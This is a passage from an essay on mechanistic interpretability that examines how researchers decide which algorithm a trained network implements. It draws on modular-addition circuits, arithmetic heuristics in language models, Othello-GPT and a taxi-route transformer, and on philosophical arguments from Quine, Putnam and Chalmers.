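| Both of these are negated or neither is | Yes | Yes |
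| The conclusion has the same letter as the "then" part | Yes | Yes |
| Both of these are negated or neither is | Yes | No |

The network did not need the last condition because of how its training set was restricted. One could test the network on an argument such as "if A then B; A; therefore not B", which violates only that condition, so the network might wrongly accept it.

Berkeley put the word "rule" in quotation marks, and some caution is appropriate. The bands show which properties accompany which activations, but the researchers inferred the rule without changing any activations to see the effect. The shared combination of bands is also only a state, and the rule would have to include how the output nodes respond to it. Still, besides confirming that the network learned modus ponens, the analysis identifies a specific way the network's version may differ from the textbook's.

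### Checking the methods on known answers

When researchers recover an algorithm from a trained network, they usually have no known correct algorithm to compare it with. One way to test their methods is to start with a network whose algorithm they already know.

Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair match and then compares the two results. The researchers chose the weights so that four nodes recorded the first result and four others the second. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The network's output matched the algorithm's in all 81² = 6,561 cases where one result was taken from another input, and in all 81³ = 531,441 cases where the two results were taken from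 two other inputs, one from each.

They also trained a network of the same design on the task, and its weights gave no visible clue to the algorithm. Distributed alignment search still found a rotation of the activations under which the algorithm was a causal abstraction of the trained network. The hand-built network helps show that the test detects the right algorithm when it is present.

Building networks by hand is impractical for longer programs. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that translates programs written in a simple language into the weights of a transformer. The programs can, for example, count tokens or sort a list. Because the compiler sets where each variable is stored, researchers can test a method of analysis by checking whether it finds the original program's variables in the correct layers.

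Passing this test is less conclusive than failing it. The compiler normally gives each variable its own place in the network, whereas training tends to spread variables over shared nodes, so a method could work well on compiled networks and badly on trained ones. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) offers an intermediate case, in which researchers choose an algorithm and set the network's weights by training it to give the outputs that the algorithm predicts after interchanges.

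Another approach is to make the trained network easier to read. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all weights forced to zero, so that each node had only a few connections. The resulting circuits are small enough to follow connection by connection, but nobody wrote the algorithms in advance, so there is no known algorithm to check an interpretation against.

One of these circuits closes quoted text in computer code with the matching quotation mark. An early node detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the place where the closing mark belongs. The researchers checked such circuits by replacing the activations of all other nodes with their averages and confirming that the model could still do the task.

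Sparse models need far more computation to train than ordinary models of similar ability, and an ordinary model may use a different algorithm for the same task. But understanding a circuit can reveal the limits of what the model has learned. In another task, a model had to decide whether to close a list in computer code with one bracket or two. Its circuit estimated how deeply the lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text instead of counting the brackets. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did.

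## Checking whether a different algorithm fits equally well

Quine raised the problem that two different grammars can fit the same speakers. The same problem can arise inside a network, because two algorithms may both fit its activations and the effects of changing them.

Two networks can both place numbers on circles to do modular addition and still use different algorithms, so finding similar circles isn't enough to show that the algorithm is the same. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Clock and the Pizza* by training two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and in the other they fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers the same weight. Both learned to add, and both represented the numbers on circles. The first used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found in their network, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock,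 while the second used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

### How the Clock and the Pizza differ

The Clock algorithm turns a hand through the angle for a and then through the angle for b. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line.

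For example, 3 + 5 and 0 + 1 both have the remainder 1 modulo 7. If the seven numbers are placed in order around a circle, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the opposite direction on the same line. The network treats both ends of the line alike by using absolute values, which ignore whether a number is positive or negative. Absolute values are easy to compute with nodes that pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with 0, because two such nodes with opposite weights add up to an absolute value. The Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which is much easier with ordinary attention.

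For one frequency, the two procedures give an answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Here are the scores for sums with the remainder 1 modulo 7, using one circle with k = 1:

| Sum | Clock: right answer | Clock: next best | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next best |
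|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both procedures always score the right answer highest here, but the Pizza's margin nearly disappears for 2 + 6. On a 12-hour dial it would disappear completely for some sums. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network's embeddings, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network still got every sum right.

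The measurement that best identifies the Pizza is distance irrelevance. To calculate it, one groups the pairs by the difference a − b and finds how much the right answer's score varies within each group:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation within groups) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

A distance irrelevance near 0 means the difference largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

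A second measurement compares the effects of slightly changing each number's embedding. The Pizza's output depends only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other number. The similarity between the two effects was 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network.

The researchers also kept one circle at a time in the Pizza network and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought it was a good match with some noise.

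A network may also use something other than a pure Clock or a pure Pizza. Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention and found a sharp transition between the two algorithms, with some networks in between that may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had cleanly circular embeddings.

### One algorithm at a higher level

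Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They base their account on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 13 of the numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and seven leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

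This doesn't work directly for a prime such as 113, which can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Suppose the right answer modulo 113 is 17. A wave with frequency 14 scores 17, 9, 25, 1 and 33 highest, and a wave with frequency 35 scores 17, 59, 88, 101 and 46 highest, so 17 is the only number in both top fives.

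They prove that randomly chosen frequencies, in a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others with high probability. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about this rate. They also found that in both Clock and Pizza networks, most nodes just after the attention heads receive the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b.

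This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but the difference between the Clock and the Pizza is still real. An engineer who removes all but one circle from a network can use the Pizza formula, but not the common algorithm, to predict which sums it will get wrong. The common algorithm is also defined so loosely that almost any successful network built from a few waves would count as using it. The claim that the networks use the same algorithm is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how much detail an algorithm includes. Researchers now study when interpretations of different networks count as equivalent, as in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

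### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

The two procedures for modular addition belonged to different networks, but a more troubling dispute concerns two accounts of the same kind of network. This network had to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of items. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. For each pair, the network had to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one and then the other.

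Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and combine permutations by multiplying the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but found instead that nodes sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 2.

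One of their examples is a node that helps determine whether two shuffles in succession move the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves it to some position m, and the node receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on whether m is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second shuffle moves the card in some position n to position 1, and the node receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on n. The total is 0 exactly when m and n are the same, which is when the card ends up in position 1. Since the node also gives 0 for negative totals, the network needs another node with the signs reversed. If either node is active, the card did not end up in position 1. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting and final position hold is enough to identify the resulting shuffle.

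Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both earlier accounts had missed. In a network trained on rearrangements of four items, they found the corners of a tetrahedron. Each way of rearranging the four corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a matrix can describe. The matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account move the corners around, and Stander and colleagues' classes specify where a particular corner goes. For five items, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

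To test the new account, they used it to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If an explanation leaves out something important, the program can't prove much. For five items, the program ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee faster than checking every pair. The new account is clearly better, but it didn't guarantee 95% accuracy for more than half of the networks.

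McCracken and colleagues treat Stander and colleagues' work as refuting the claim that networks generally multiply matrices. Wu and colleagues hold that both accounts were incomplete, which seems more accurate because the weights contain both the matrices' pattern of movement and the classes. Explanations that seem incompatible may each describe part of one mechanism, and it can take a third analysis of the weights to find out.

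### Counting the explanations of a small network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied the problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by choosing networks so small that they could enumerate the explanations. One network had two inputs, two layers of three nodes and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse.

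The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answers by themselves, then for ways to label the circuits' nodes with logical operations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed every interchange test. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

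An invented example with two nodes shows how the same activations can support two labellings:

| Inputs | First node | Second node | Output (the smaller of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If we count a node as "on" when its activation is at least 1, the first node detects "at least one", the second detects "not both", and the output is 1 when both nodes are on. If we count a node as on only when its activation is 2, the first detects "both", the second detects "neither", and the output is 1 when both nodes are off. An interchange can decide between these labellings. If we copy the first node's activation of 2 from the last row into the middle row, the output should be 1 under the first labelling and 0 under the second, and it stays at 1. But the 159 places Méloux and colleagues found had already passed tests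 of this kind.

Widening the layers from two nodes to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one place that passed the interchange tests, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These numbers overstate the conflict in one respect, because two explanations can both be right. A network may contain two separate routes to the answer, each of which works when the other is removed, and each explanation may describe one of them. The task also allows very few tests, because two inputs that are each 0 or 1 have only four combinations. When the researchers trained one network on more logical operations at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell significantly. This suggests that training a network to do more leaves fewer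 explanations, although many remained.

### A codebook that makes any algorithm fit

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. Under certain assumptions, if researchers may use any reversible mapping, every algorithm that gives the same answers as a network is a causal abstraction of it, in the sense tested by interchanges. A reversible mapping translates each pattern of activations in a layer into new coordinates and back. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations.

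Suppose we want to show that a network for two-digit addition computes a carry. If every addition problem produces different activations, the codebook can give each problem its own coordinates. We label one coordinate the carry. A real number has unlimited decimal places, so this coordinate alone can identify the whole problem, which determines the carry. A spare coordinate records everything the algorithm has computed so far.

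The second step extends the codebook to cover interchanges. Copying the carry coordinate from 15 + 85 into a run on 15 + 82 gives a combination of coordinates that no ordinary sum produces. The codebook has no entry yet for translating this combination back into activations, so we can choose one. The algorithm predicts 107, so we choose an unused activation pattern that makes the network output 107. Once we have done this for every such combination, the network passes every interchange test.

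The network itself need not have any mechanism for carrying. It could look up each sum separately, as long as its layers met the assumptions, because our codebook would supply the right pattern for every test. The same procedure would show that the network adds by counting up. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
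- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a node to spare in each layer
- the network gives the right answers.

The second assumption rules out a layer that holds only the final position on the Clock's circles, because 60 + 70 and 5 + 12 look the same there modulo 113. Sutter and colleagues prove that this assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if rounding is ignored. Real computers do round, so a single number can't hold unlimited information. The theorem still matters because mappings of this kind also work in practice.

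Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible mapping, even models with random weights, which had learned nothing, reached near-perfect interchange accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to networks that can do the task. The mapping must have supplied most of the competence, as an overly powerful probe can.

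### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers made a similar argument about physical objects long before researchers made it about networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple computing machine that moves from one state to another. A rock passes through a series of physical states as its molecules move. If we label the first "5 and 5", the second "carry 1" and the third "100", we can say that the rock has added 15 and 85. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

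The natural reply is that a real adding machine would have done something else if the input had been 15 + 82, while the labels for the rock describe only one run. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a wall does not produce independent outputs for different inputs, and that relabelling its states cannot change this. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that Putnam's argument also has a version that covers all possible runs, which defines states arbitrarily, for example as "this state or that one".

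Chalmers replied by requiring more structure. On his account, each part of the computation must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the causal relations between the parts must match. A calculator with a separate carry component could meet this standard, but one undivided state of a rock could not.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind, because causal abstraction was meant to make requirements like Chalmers's precise. The codebook gives every variable its own coordinate, and changing the coordinate has the predicted effect. In another respect the theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim, since it shows only that a network which adds correctly can be matched to any algorithm for adding, not that a rock can add. This is very close to Quine's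 challenge, but it concerns activations instead of sentences.

### Which mappings to allow

Most researchers restrict mappings to linear ones, such as rotations. One reason is that nodes respond to weighted sums, so information that a weighted sum can pick out is available to the next layer. The Pizza illustrates why this restriction is sensible. The sums 0 + 1 and 3 + 5 both have remainder 1 modulo 7, but their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, so no weighted sum with a single cut-off can group them together and exclude the midpoints for other remainders. The midpoint determines the remainder (except at the centre), but the network needs more computation before it can use the remainder.

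In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings also rose roughly along with one Pythia model's performance on the task with names, which the model began to learn after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. However, linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they too may contribute some of the ability.

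A linear restriction could also miss real mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that use the direction of an activation pattern to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store the symbol's place in a sequence. This code isn't linear. As of 2025, they knew of no large pretrained language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly. Linearity is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for language models, but researchers still have to check it.

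Another option is to require success on unseen inputs. The codebook in the proof contains a separate choice for each combination, so it can't predict what a new combination will do. Sutter and colleagues' mapping did badly when they tested it on names they had not used to train it. Geiger and colleagues place most weight on this kind of test, because they think explanations of an ability should help predict behaviour in new cases. They cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would respond to variants of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

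The new inputs have to differ in a relevant way from those used to fit the mapping, so holding back some examples at random is not enough. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings generalised to unseen examples with familiar names, even in models with random weights. It also helps to apply the same mapping to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores, much as Hewitt and Liang compared their probes with a control task.

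Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one of the remaining explanations, and they ask whether we should reject an explanation just because it involves one more node than its rival. There is also a trade-off between a mapping's simplicity and its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance them.

Still, simplicity can rule out the worst mappings if we count the codebook as part of the explanation. To make carrying fit a network that only looks up two-digit sums, the codebook needs an entry for each of the 8,100 sums with its carry reversed. That makes it as long as the table of answers that the carrying rule was supposed to replace. The codebook for a calculator with one carry component needs only one line. Wu and colleagues' program similarly requires an explanation to reduce the work of proving that the network is accurate.

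The last restriction is that an explanation should agree with how training formed the network. Geiger and colleagues argue that predicting what further training will do to a system requires understanding how it learns. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler mappings succeeded as training progressed, which suggests that training was building the structure. A mapping that works equally well before training can't explain what the network has learned.

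A network's training history is only evidence of its structure. If an engineer typed in a trained network's weights by hand, the copy would have the same mechanism and so, on Davies's account, the same tacit knowledge, even though it had never learned anything. Quine's Danish pupils are different because their schooling determined which grammar guided them.

### Whether the choice depends on our purposes

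Geiger and colleagues don't think any of these restrictions belongs in the definition of implementing an algorithm. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some reversible mapping exists, because we can use the mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms. The restrictions matter for whether implementation in this sense explains anything, and the right ones may depend on the type of system and the task.

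Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One component computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No component computes whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it, because the second pair matches exactly when the two components have the same output. We can treat this sameness as a variable and find operations on the circuit that change it, though these rewire the second component rather than just change its output. Geiger and colleagues allow that this circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair separately, but they understand why many people would deny it. They suggest that the intuition behind this denial is really about what makes a good explanation.

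The claim that a network carries is stronger than an instrumental ascription, even though our purposes determine which mappings count. Our purposes only select the test, and an engineer who wants to repair a network may need a stricter one than someone who wants to forecast its answers. Once we have decided to use rotations and unseen numbers, the network's weights determine whether it passes. An instrumentalist would therefore be only partly right to treat "the network carries" as one more description that we adopt because it is useful.

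Davies's requirement of a causal common factor gives another reason to reject the codebook, one that does not depend on our purposes. In the proof, we choose a separate pattern of activations for each combination because it leads to the right answer. The network need not contain any one mechanism that produces the effect of a carry in every case, so the cases may be united only by the codebook, which is not part of the network. This still leaves Wright's problem of what counts as one state, about which researchers may reasonably disagree.

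*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects constitutive claims about computation more generally. It describes an "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating a computational description as constituting the underlying physical reality rather than as just a useful way to describe it. This objection is fair for the codebook but less convincing for a calculator with a single component for carrying. Whether such a component exists is a causal question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether we call what it does computation.

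Two algorithms may both pass every reasonable test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different underlying entities. The safest claim is then limited to what the algorithms share. A researcher who could not tell whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm could still say that it represents numbers as positions on circles and combines them. That could be enough to credit the network with tacit knowledge of the rule for adding around a cycle, but not to predict which sums it would get wrong if it lost a circle.

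## Judging networks that combine many partial rules

Unlike the networks that add around a circle, which learned only one task, language models learn many. Researchers who look inside them often find a collection of heuristics rather than one general rule or a table of answers. A heuristic is a regularity that gives all or part of the right answer for a limited class of inputs.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on work by Anthropic's researchers to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is around 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

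Neither pathway can add by itself, but together they give the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Two partial rules can therefore form a general method. This method has no separate step for carrying, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. So a network that worked this way for every two-digit sum could know a rule for addition without knowing the rule for carrying.

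Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for concluding that a network lacks understanding because a simple heuristic contributes to its answers. The inference is reasonable for a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more", since nothing else in the pupil's method corrects the resulting mistakes. In a network, other pathways may or may not correct them, so researchers have to examine how the heuristics combine.

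### Heuristics for arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where blocks of nodes in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 nodes per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

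The researchers then recorded which pairs of numbers made each of these nodes active, and compared the results with simple patterns:

| Type of heuristic | Example of when a node is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | One number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
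| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

They counted a match when the heuristic covered at least 60% of the pairs that activated the node most. By this standard, they classified 91% of the 3,200 most important nodes for each operation.

Each active node slightly raises the scores of certain answers. For 226 − 68, one node might raise the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results with remainder 2 after division by 3. The first two nodes both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 gets a boost from all three.

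To test whether the heuristics cause the right answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the nodes for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that the heuristic covered, and by less on other prompts. Switching off nodes from several heuristics that covered the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off as many nodes from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off only 25 nodes per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero. Most of the models' accuracy therefore depends on these nodes, though usually not on any single heuristic.

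The researchers describe the heuristics as memorised, but the heuristics are not a table of answers. There are 301² = 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, so 3,200 nodes are too few to store a separate answer for each pair. A node that responds to results between 150 and 180 also has to combine both numbers, which is part of subtraction.

Llama-3-8B got 97% of additions in this range right. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant nodes on average than the ones it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the right answer. A shortage of heuristics therefore does not explain the models' errors. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that nodes in three Llama models mostly keep the same type of heuristic whether a problem is written in symbols, words or computer code, though less consistently for division.

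### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and argue that all three use a form of the Clock algorithm.

According to their account, the models represent numbers on a helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase. One component rises steadily with the number, while others go round in circles. For a number n, the components are

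n, and cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

That makes nine components. The period T is how far one counts before the position on the circle repeats. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 is 3.6 turns from the start and 59 is 5.9 turns. Their sum is 9.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the total is 0.95 of a turn, which fixes the last two digits as 95. The steady component can distinguish 95 from 195.

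In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two helices to the last position. Blocks of nodes in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number with the ones the nine-part formula predicts for the right number. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the real activations. A formula using powers of n instead of circles raised it by only 3.09.

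Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the nodes combine the helices using trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this computation, which is the central step in their account. They also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. The helix fitted less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Both teams analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement. The teams may instead be describing the same mechanism at different levels.

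Suppose a node receives a wave that peaks when a sum ends in 5, and the node is active when the wave exceeds half its maximum. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. Since cos 36° ≈ 0.81 and cos 72° ≈ 0.31, the node is active for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. Someone who studied this node alone would call it a heuristic. But ten such nodes, one centred on each digit, could place every sum at the right point on the circle. Switching off one node would mainly affect sums with certain last digits, whereas erasing the circle would affect all sums.

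Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 nodes in layer 18 that fall into separate clusters, each computing the sum on a circle with a particular period. The model uses the same nodes for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not rotate August by six places, even though it represents the months on a circle of 12.

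Patching supports this explanation. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the expected answer was February. These patches produced the expected answer about as often as the model answered such questions correctly unaided. Patches in the other direction, from months into ordinary sums, produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large. Nodes that work only for a list of familiar sums would not explain these results.

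This makes the conflict much smaller. Nodes with narrow patterns could carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In Marr's terms, the helix belongs to the algorithmic level and the individual nodes to the level of implementation. A disagreement remains about how well the nodes fit together. They implement an algorithm if they cover every position on each circle evenly, but Nikankin and colleagues' phrase "bag of heuristics" is a better description if they have irregular gaps and overlaps. The evidence suggests something in between. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular signals ten times as strong to steer the answers reliably, so other parts of the model probably affect the answers too.

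As with behavioural tests, it helps to write down the rival explanations in advance. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparisons of quantities with units. It tests how well the correct rule and several heuristics each predict a model's answers, and how well each matches the effects of interventions.

### A board inside a network

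Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts what followed.

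Othello-GPT almost always produced legal moves, even in games that began with a move to C5. The researchers had withheld all such games, about a quarter of the possible ones, from its training data, so it could not have been repeating games it had memorised.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or nothing. Simple probes based on weighted sums did badly, but more flexible ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes worked almost perfectly if they were trained to label pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

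The change of labels matters because a disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and you are playing black. Detecting a black disc therefore means checking whether the disc's owner matches the player who has black, which no weighted sum with a single cut-off can do. The flexible probes could do this check themselves, so their success was weaker evidence of how the network stores the board.

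Both teams also altered the activations. When they changed the recorded colour of a disc or erased it, Othello-GPT chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. So the network uses its record of the board to choose moves.

The phrase "knows the rules of Othello" can obscure the difference between two rules. The first determines which moves are legal on a given board, and the second determines how a move changes the board. The interventions test the first, because the researchers set up a new board in the activations and observed what the network did with it. They provide much less evidence about how the network updates its record of the board.

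In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors argued that Othello-GPT had learned a bag of heuristics. Millière and Buckner describe the network as combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than using a single, concise algorithm to work out the board. A hypothetical rule is "if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, B4 now belongs to the opponent." This is right if the opponent's discs enclose B4, but if A4 was legal only because of discs in another direction, it is wrong and other heuristics would have to outweigh it.

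A network can keep an accurate record of the board in a messy way. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, whereas no heuristic is likely to generalise to every arithmetic result. Othello-GPT's mechanism may also vary during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that in the last few moves the model relied less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler heuristics are enough when few squares are empty.

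Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites different descriptions of the same thing, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts or keeps track of a changing situation. It has principled understanding when a compact circuit replaces many memorised facts. They place Othello-GPT's record of the board in the second tier. Only the third tier resembles knowledge of a general rule, and a network could have the second without the third.

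### A taxi network with an impossible map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed behavioural tests for whether good predictions rest on a coherent model of a domain. In their best-known example, from 2024, a transformer learned to predict Manhattan taxis' turns from each ride's origin, destination and previous turns. The most accurate version, trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time.

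One test reconstructed the street map implied by the network's routes, and the map contained impossible streets. Another repeatedly forced the taxi off course, and performance deteriorated sharply. A third compared two partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The network should have accepted the same continuations for both, but often did not. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

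Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and disagreed. They found a pattern of activation for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.6% of these, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations whether the taxi was there. Adding the pattern for a new position could make the network act as if the taxi had moved there.

To test whether the network represented the streets, the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a turn and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They call the map "highly faithful", which is somewhat generous given the 76.6%, but it is clearly much better than the map implied by the network's mistakes.

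They trace most of those mistakes to the network losing track of the taxi's position. In training, rides began 9 moves from their destination, but in the map test the median distance was 32. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Removing this interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

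The comparison of routes was also misleading. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the network's activations correctly represented both routes as leading to the same intersection. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the network into unfamiliar situations.

A tester who counts only legal turns can overestimate how well the network knows where it is. The network gives similar patterns to intersections that allow the same turns, so it can mistake one for another and still move legally. Vafa and colleagues found a similar tendency in other sequence models in 2025.

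A map of Manhattan is mostly a collection of facts, and no rule would let the network work out a street it had never encountered. The way the network uses the map is more like a rule, since it combines a position with a turn to get the next position. A separate mechanism represents the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places. The claim that the network "knows its way around Manhattan" therefore covers several abilities that can fail separately.

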